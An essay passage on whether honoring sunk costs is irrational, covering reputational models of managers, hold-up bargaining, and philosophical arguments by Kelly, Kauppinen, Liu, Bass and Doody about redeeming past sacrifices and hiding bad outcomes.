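Reputation can also make it rational to continue a project that everyone else would be better off without. In a 1989 model by the economists Kanodia, Bushman and Dickhaut, a manager who drops a project reveals that he chose badly, which suggests that he lacks talent. He can protect his reputation by carrying on.

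Suppose half of all managers are talented. Talented managers choose a good project 80% of the time and the others 40% of the time. A manager privately learns that his project is bad and that finishing it will cost the firm another 5 and bring in only 2. If he drops it, the owners will lower their estimate of the chance that he is talented from 1/2 to 1/4. If every manager continues with bad projects, the owners learn nothing from seeing him continue, at least until the results come in. If the lower estimate would reduce his future pay by 1, he is better off continuing, and the firm loses 3.

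His decision is rational for him but bad for the owners. An observer who treats the firm as a single decision-maker could misread it as the firm throwing good money after bad, when the manager is spending the firm's money to protect his pay. A new manager who had not chosen the project would have no such reason to continue. *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?* cites an unpublished 2001 paper by Barron and colleagues reporting that firms are significantly more likely to cancel projects when top managers leave, though the essay warns that this could reflect office politics.

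Closer supervision may lead people to hide their mistakes better. The essay also quotes a 2002 study of a bank by McNamara and colleagues. When a loan officer downgraded a borrower, the bank increased monitoring or put someone else in charge. The threat of these measures made officers more likely to keep rating risky borrowers too favorably, and lending to those borrowers then grew by more than 30% on average.

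If managers are protecting their reputations, they should be quicker to quit when quitting reveals less about their ability. *Investment Busts, Reputation, and the Temptation to Blend in with the Crowd* (Grenadier, Malenko and Strebulaev 2013) models an industry in which a public shock forces a few firms to abandon projects regardless of their managers' talent. Many other managers then abandon their own failing projects to blend in with them. Before the shock, the chance to hide a failure this way gives managers a further reason to wait, so "living dead" projects accumulate. A manager who just couldn't bear to waste past spending would have no reason to time his exit this way.

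Reputation probably doesn't explain everything firms do. Guenzel's *In Too Deep* studied mergers in which the buyer had agreed to pay a fixed number of its own shares, so market-wide stock movements changed the final price after the deal was binding. Going from the lower to the upper quartile of these cost changes reduced by 8–9% the rate at which firms later sold the acquired business. A rise in the market doesn't reflect a manager's talent, so the 1989 model does not readily explain this result, which Guenzel attributes to the decision-makers' own response to sunk costs. But Mattei's *Social and Reputational Drivers of Sunk-Cost Sensitivity in Individual and Collective Decision-Making* found in three preregistered studies that people persisted to protect their reputations and relationships, and that the effect faded when they had no audience or obligation to others.

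Politicians face especially strong pressure to honor sunk costs. Walton quotes a Senator Denton, who called it "an unconscionable waste" to end a public works program that had already cost $1.1 billion. Mattei finds that voters reward leaders who stay committed. A senator may therefore be right that stopping a program would lose him votes, but if it continues, taxpayers pay for the rest of it.

### Dividing the gains

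Caring about sunk costs can benefit both sides when one person must invest before they bargain over the proceeds. Suppose an investor can spend 6 to create a surplus of 10, which he and a partner will then divide. If he expects an equal split, he won't invest, because he would get 5 and lose 1, and the two of them miss a possible net gain of 4. Economists call this a hold-up problem. If they instead repay his 6 first and split the remaining 4, each comes out 2 ahead.

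Carmichael and MacLeod (2003), in *Caring About Sunk Costs*, argue that concern for sunk costs can solve problems of this kind when the stakes are small. According to *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?*, their model favors a rule under which a person's share rises with his own sunk investment and falls with the other person's. Once most people follow such a rule, people who follow a different one do not gain enough to displace it. Carpenter and Matthews (2003), in *Crying Over Spilt Milk*, show that the specific rule of repaying everyone's investment and then splitting the rest equally can also evolve under some conditions.

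Repaying the investor's cost and then splitting the remaining surplus equally does not encourage overspending. If an investment costs *c* and creates a surplus of *S*, the investor's net gain is (*S* − *c*)/2, so he gains whenever the investment is worth more than it costs, and he gains more by keeping the cost down. If the whole surplus were split equally without repaying him, he would refuse any investment that cost more than half of what it created.

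The investor is honoring a sunk cost in the full sense of the definition. Suppose his partner offers him 5 after he has spent 6, and he will get nothing if he refuses. He would accept 5 if the surplus had cost him nothing to create, but he refuses because it does not cover what he spent. If his partner knows this in advance, she will offer more, and he will never have to refuse.

Weatherson is unimpressed by such strategic advantages. He compares them to the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed toward each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver can win by visibly throwing his steering wheel out of the window, which forces the other to swerve. Weatherson calls this "a neat stunt" that becomes a very bad strategy if circumstances change a little. The other driver may not see him do it, or may have thrown out his own wheel. Likewise, if the investor's surplus turns out to be only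 5, his partner cannot repay his 6 however fair she wants to be. If he insists on the 6, he gives up the 2.5 he could have had from an equal split.

The disposition may still be worth having despite these risks, depending on how often it secures a good bargain and how often it wrecks one. But the investor's position is harder to defend than the driver's, because the driver has no choice left once the steering wheel is gone, while the investor can still accept the 5. He is thinking about the future if he refuses so that later partners will treat him better. But if no one will ever know that he refused, he gives up 5 for nothing, however well the habit has served him before.

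## Whether finishing can give past sacrifices a point

Suppose a botanist gives up his evenings for twenty years to write a guide to the plants of an island, and dies with one chapter missing. A colleague could write that chapter, or she could spend the same months on a short guide of her own, which would be just as useful and just as enjoyable to write. Nobody else knows about the manuscript, so her reputation is not at stake. She may still feel that she should finish her friend's guide, because otherwise his twenty years will have been for nothing.

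The philosopher Thomas Kelly defends reasons of this kind in *Sunk Costs, Rationality, and Acting for the Sake of the Past* (2004).

1. Later events can settle whether a past sacrifice was in vain.
2. A person can reasonably prefer that her own sacrifices, or other people's, not be in vain.
3. What she does now sometimes determines whether they were.
4. So she can have a reason to finish something that she would not have if nobody had made the sacrifice.

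The Marginal Revolution blog post *When is it rational to honor sunk costs?* quotes Kelly's explanation that sacrifices are not in vain if they "causally contribute to the realization of some valuable state of affairs." Someone who makes sure that past sacrifices contribute in this way "redeems" them.

The first premise doesn't require changing the past. Antti Kauppinen (2020), in *Prudence, Sunk Costs, and the Temporally Extended Self*, borrows an example from the philosopher Arthur Danto. In 1618, even someone who knew everything that had happened that year could not have known that the Thirty Years' War had begun, because that depended on what happened later. Similarly, whether the botanist spent twenty years on a book that people use depends on whether anyone finishes it.

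Kelly can therefore accept that a sunk cost is the same under every option, but whether it was in vain may still depend on which option is chosen. The colleague also fits the definition of honoring sunk costs, although the cost was someone else's. If her friend had taken only two weeks to write the same chapters, she would have the same manuscript but less reason to prefer it to her own book.

She might also feel guilty if she left the guide unfinished. Kauppinen reports that Kelly does not count avoiding such feelings as honoring a sunk cost, because they lie in the future. A pill that made her forget the manuscript would spare her the guilt, but her friend's work would still go to waste. When a reader of Weatherson's blog post suggested that Kelly was really describing investments in reputation, Weatherson replied that Kelly meant something stronger, that it can be right to do one thing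 because it makes sense of an earlier one.

### What redemption must be worth

An invented example shows how much this reason would have to weigh. A researcher can pay 30 for another round of work on a drug, with a 20% chance of a result worth 100. The round brings in 20 on average, so it loses her 10. Suppose that success would also redeem her past sacrifices, and that this is worth *R* to her. She should continue only if

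*0.2 × (100 + R) > 30*,

which means that *R* must be more than 50. Redemption has to be worth five times the average loss because she gets it only if she succeeds.

The reason can also grow as her losses do. Suppose redemption is worth half of whatever she has sacrificed so far.

| Sacrificed so far | Value of redeeming it | Value of one more round |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60 | 30 | −4 |
| 90 | 45 | −1 |
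| 120 | 60 | +2 |
| 150 | 75 | +5 |

After losing 90 she should stop, but after losing 120 she should go on, and each further failure makes the next round look better. If the chance of success stays at 20%, she will spend another 150 on average to get a result worth 100. People sometimes defend a failing war the same way, saying that the fallen will have died in vain if the fighting stops. Continued fighting will add more deaths, and the same argument will apply to them.

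But someone who cares about waste should also care about the next sacrifice, which will probably be in vain too. If the researcher can do only one more round, she has an 80% chance of wasting the new 30 as well. Counting that waste at half its size, as in the table, adds an average loss of 0.8 × 15 = 12. Redeeming her past sacrifices would then have to be worth more than 110 to justify the round.

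Portmore (2007) proposes another limit in *Welfare, Achievement, and Self-Sacrifice*. He argues that redeeming one's own sacrifices makes one's life go better, and more so the greater they were, but that it can never do more than make up for them, so there is no point in making sacrifices just to redeem them later. How fully a result redeems a sacrifice depends on how worthwhile the person would have considered the sacrifice had she known the result. After losing 120, the researcher could at best end up spending 150 on something worth 100, which she would have refused to do at the start. Success would redeem her sacrifices only in part, and presumably a smaller part after each failed round. If so, the value of redemption need not keep rising with her losses.

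### Which sacrifices deserve redeeming

Weatherson objects that Kelly needs a fuller account of which past actions are worth honoring. His example is the Boston Red Sox, who kept playing Tony Clark long after it was clear that he would not justify his $5 million salary. Kelly has an answer to this example, because a batter who can't hit does not help the team win, so playing him redeems nothing. The objection is harder to answer when finishing would achieve something. Suppose a man has spent three years on a matchstick cathedral that he no longer likes. He can make those years contribute to a finished cathedral, but it is not obvious that he has any reason to. Kelly tends to call the acts that merit redemption "sacrifices," and Weatherson wonders what makes a sacrifice worth redeeming.

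Portmore thinks it is enough that the result would have made the sacrifice worthwhile in the person's own eyes, though he leaves room for the stricter view that the aim must really be worth pursuing. Kauppinen takes the stricter view. He imagines someone who grew up in a cult, worked for years at filling a lake with trash, and now develops solar cells. If he could complete only one project, he should choose the solar cells because they are more worthwhile. If he had instead abandoned the solar cells to join the cult, he would do better to go back to them. This supplies part of the theory that Weatherson wants from Kelly, but it makes the case for finishing depend heavily on the project's value, which a forward-looking person would consider anyway.

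Another question is whether redemption has to serve the original aim. In a passage that Doody quotes, Kelly describes a desire that sacrifices help bring about the state of affairs "in the pursuit of which those sacrifices were originally made." Kauppinen allows other aims to count, as does Liu's *Prudential Redemption and Its Significance* (2024). In one of Liu's examples, a man learns from his divorce how badly he handles conflict, becomes more conciliatory, and wins a promotion as a result. On Liu's account, the promotion redeems the failed marriage because the lesson he learned connects the two.

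If the lessons learned from a sacrifice can redeem it, quitting can redeem it too. Apple's Lisa computer, launched in 1983 at about $10,000, was an expensive failure. But as IESE Business School's *No, honoring sunk costs is not always irrational* (2025) recounts, Apple used its windows, icons and mouse in the Macintosh a year later. The researcher with the failing drug might likewise redeem her lost years better by applying what she has learned to another project than by paying for another attempt with a 20% chance of success. The wish to redeem a sacrifice is then a reason to make good use of it, whether or not that means continuing.

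The philosopher Gilbert Harman observed that people often adopt new ends so that their past efforts will have served some purpose. This can be sensible, but it also makes it easy to invent a purpose after the fact, as the man with the matchsticks could do by deciding that he has always wanted to run a matchstick museum.

### Can a preference about the past be mistaken?

Standard decision theory places no limits on what people may prefer as long as their preferences are coherent. An economist who accepts everything Kelly says about how later events affect the past therefore cannot use the theory to argue that caring about those effects is unreasonable.

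Kauppinen uses a concert to illustrate the problem. Someone pays $120 for a ticket to see a band called Televisionhead, then receives a free ticket for the same night to see The Fillers, whom he likes better. He goes to see Televisionhead to avoid wasting the $120. He may prefer The Fillers to Televisionhead but still prefer seeing Televisionhead with the ticket he bought to seeing The Fillers and throwing that ticket away. These preferences are coherent, and if he has them, the standard theory implies that it would be irrational for him to see The Fillers.

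The philosopher Robert Bass, in a paper also titled *Sunk Costs*, finds the same difficulty with promises. Suppose someone makes a promise to a dying friend, nobody else knows about it, and she would gain a little by breaking it. A forward-looking calculation favors breaking the promise, yet most people would be especially reluctant to do so. A decision theorist can explain this reluctance by supposing that the person values being someone who keeps promises. But the concertgoer can equally value being someone who honors sunk costs. Bass takes this as a sign that the standard theory is incomplete, not that the two are equally sensible. He suspects that completing the theory would require saying which preferences are better to have.

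Bass suggests that a composer might have reason to finish a half-written symphony because its movements are worth more together than apart. But that reason would be just as good if she had found the first half in a drawer instead of writing it herself. He adds that the composing itself forms a whole, and that its earlier stages are worth more if she completes it. Her past effort matters in its own right only if this second claim is true.

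Kauppinen agrees with economists that using the Televisionhead ticket is irrational, but he thinks they can explain why only by criticizing the preference itself. He follows the philosopher John Broome, who holds that it is rational to prefer one alternative to another only if they differ in some good or bad respect. Kauppinen therefore proposes that a past investment is a sunk cost for someone if and only if nothing they can do, now or later, will make a noteworthy difference to its value for them. Using the ticket would not make the $120 a noticeably better investment, so the money is a sunk cost and the ticket holder should ignore it.

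Under this principle, some unrecoverable costs are not sunk. Kauppinen can therefore say that honoring sunk costs is always irrational and still agree with much of what Kelly says about redemption. In the usual sense of "sunk," he defends some cases of honoring sunk costs and rejects others.

In one of Kauppinen's cases, Jerry, a law graduate who has recovered from alcoholism and addiction, must choose between helping immigrants and helping young people, many of whom have problems with drugs or alcohol. Kauppinen stipulates that Jerry would be equally successful and happy in either job and do equal good, and that he would never think about his past if he worked with immigrants. Even so, Kauppinen believes that Jerry has a reason to work with the young people, because his worst years would then contribute to something worthwhile.

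Jerry would not be continuing a project, since he didn't drink in order to become a better lawyer. The example is also hard to judge by intuition. In real life, someone with his history might be better at the job, which would be a forward-looking reason to take it. The stipulation that he would do equal good in either job removes this reason, but it may still influence how readers judge the case.

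Kauppinen argues more generally that the success of past efforts matters. Suppose two people study hard for an entrance exam, one passes and the other fails, and both die before the results come out. He thinks the life of the one who passed went better in one respect, even if the two felt the same. Anyone who believes that only experiences make a life go well will disagree. For those who accept his judgment, the ticket and Jerry's past differ mainly in how much is at stake, since buying a ticket takes little effort and barely counts as pursuing an aim.

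Liu adapts Jerry's story with numbers. Ben's years of alcoholism count as −50, a job at a prestigious law firm would be worth 50, and a job helping young offenders with substance abuse problems would be worth 30. If he joins the law firm, the total is −50 + 50 = 0. If the other job fully redeems his past, the −50 no longer counts toward his life as a whole, and the total is 30. By this arithmetic, he should take the lower-valued job if it removes more than 40% of the weight of those years.

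However, Liu does not claim that the years were any less bad at the time. A skeptic can point out that Ben gives up 20 in the future without being better off at any moment. Whether he has a reason to do so depends on whether a life can be better as a whole without being better at any time.

In *Choices without preferences*, Sher, Müller-Trede and McKenzie (2025) analyze decisions by people who cannot rank some of their options. According to IESE Business School, where Müller-Trede teaches, they argue that such people can rationally stick with what they chose for the sake of consistency and stability. A student who can't say whether medicine or music would be better for her may have to pick one arbitrarily, and if she keeps switching she will finish neither. But she would have the same reason to stick with her choice if her first year had been free and effortless. The argument also doesn't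 apply to the opera ticket holder, who knows that she would rather stay home.

### Hiding a bad outcome

Doody thinks people feel the pull of sunk costs for a less noble reason than redemption. He says a person has suffered "diachronic misfortune" if her choices led to an outcome she likes less than one she could have reached by choosing differently. It need not be her fault, since anyone who loses a sensible bet suffers it. He thinks people feel pressure to continue when quitting would make such a misfortune obvious, but continuing would allow a plausible story in which it never happened. If the ticket holder stays home, she has clearly paid $100 for nothing. If she goes, other people can believe she wanted to see the opera all along, and she may come to believe it too.

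Doody tells the opera story in two ways. In *Binding*, the buyer finds opera tedious but wants to become someone who loves it, so he buys a ticket to make himself go whether he feels like it or not. In *Betting*, he buys a ticket only to have the option of going if he is in the mood. Doody expects him to feel some pressure to go in both cases, even when he would rather stay home. In *Betting*, this can't be pressure to keep to his plan, because he planned to go only if he felt like it.

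Doody thinks that the desire for redemption that Kelly describes could explain *Binding* but doubts that it explains *Betting*. This seems right, because in *Binding* an evening at the opera is a step toward the taste the buyer wants to acquire. In *Betting*, the buyer paid for the chance of an enjoyable evening, and sitting through an opera he doesn't enjoy will not give him one. He can hide his bad luck by going, but he can't redeem the $100. Kelly's argument may therefore not cover the most familiar example of a sunk cost.

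The camper with the rented raincoat feels no pressure to wear it because she has nothing to gain by pretending. Everyone can see that the sun is shining, and nobody would believe that she had always wanted to wear a raincoat in it. Doody adds that she might feel some pressure if her companions belonged to a Society for Raincoat Appreciation. His account can also explain the pro-rata effect. Finishing renovating a house may make it plain that the owner would have been better off never buying it, while selling it unfinished and investing the money elsewhere can obscure this. He cites several experiments in which the sunk cost effect shrank when participants and experimenters could both see that investing more would be worse than never having started, but he admits that the evidence is scant.

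The desire to hide failure can also sustain a bad project more easily than the desire to redeem past sacrifices can. The researcher redeems her sacrifices only if the next round succeeds, but she can delay admitting failure just by paying for that round. If the delay is worth more than 10 to her, she will continue.

Whether this is a *good* reason is a separate question. Doody argues that people depend on being chosen as teammates, and that those who seem unlucky or fickle are less likely to be chosen. Over time, people have therefore come to want a flattering story for its own sake, much as they like sweet things because sugar provides energy. He thinks it isn't unreasonable to keep up appearances when nobody is watching, just as it isn't unreasonable to enjoy an artificial sweetener that provides no energy. But the comparison can also support the opposite conclusion, since a taste for sweetness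 leads many people to eat too much sugar. A person who hides her bad bets from herself may also fail to learn from them.

Doody anticipates the complaint that he promises to defend honoring sunk costs but instead defends a desire to save face. He replies that we can imagine the exploding ticket without its bomb, but we cannot imagine someone buying a ticket and then staying home without revealing a misfortune. This seems too strong, because someone who told nobody about the ticket and will soon forget it herself reveals nothing to anyone by staying home. Doody allows for an imagined audience, but even then her concern is the audience's opinion.

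His other reply, which follows Kelly, does not depend on that claim. If honoring sunk costs means giving weight to a cost purely because it is sunk, he doubts that anyone does it. If it means what people do in the standard examples, it can be reasonable. Since a fallacy has to be both common and irrational, he concludes that neither is a fallacy. He does not think the textbooks are entirely wrong, because they assume a reader who wants to make money, and he agrees that such a reader should ignore sunk costs.
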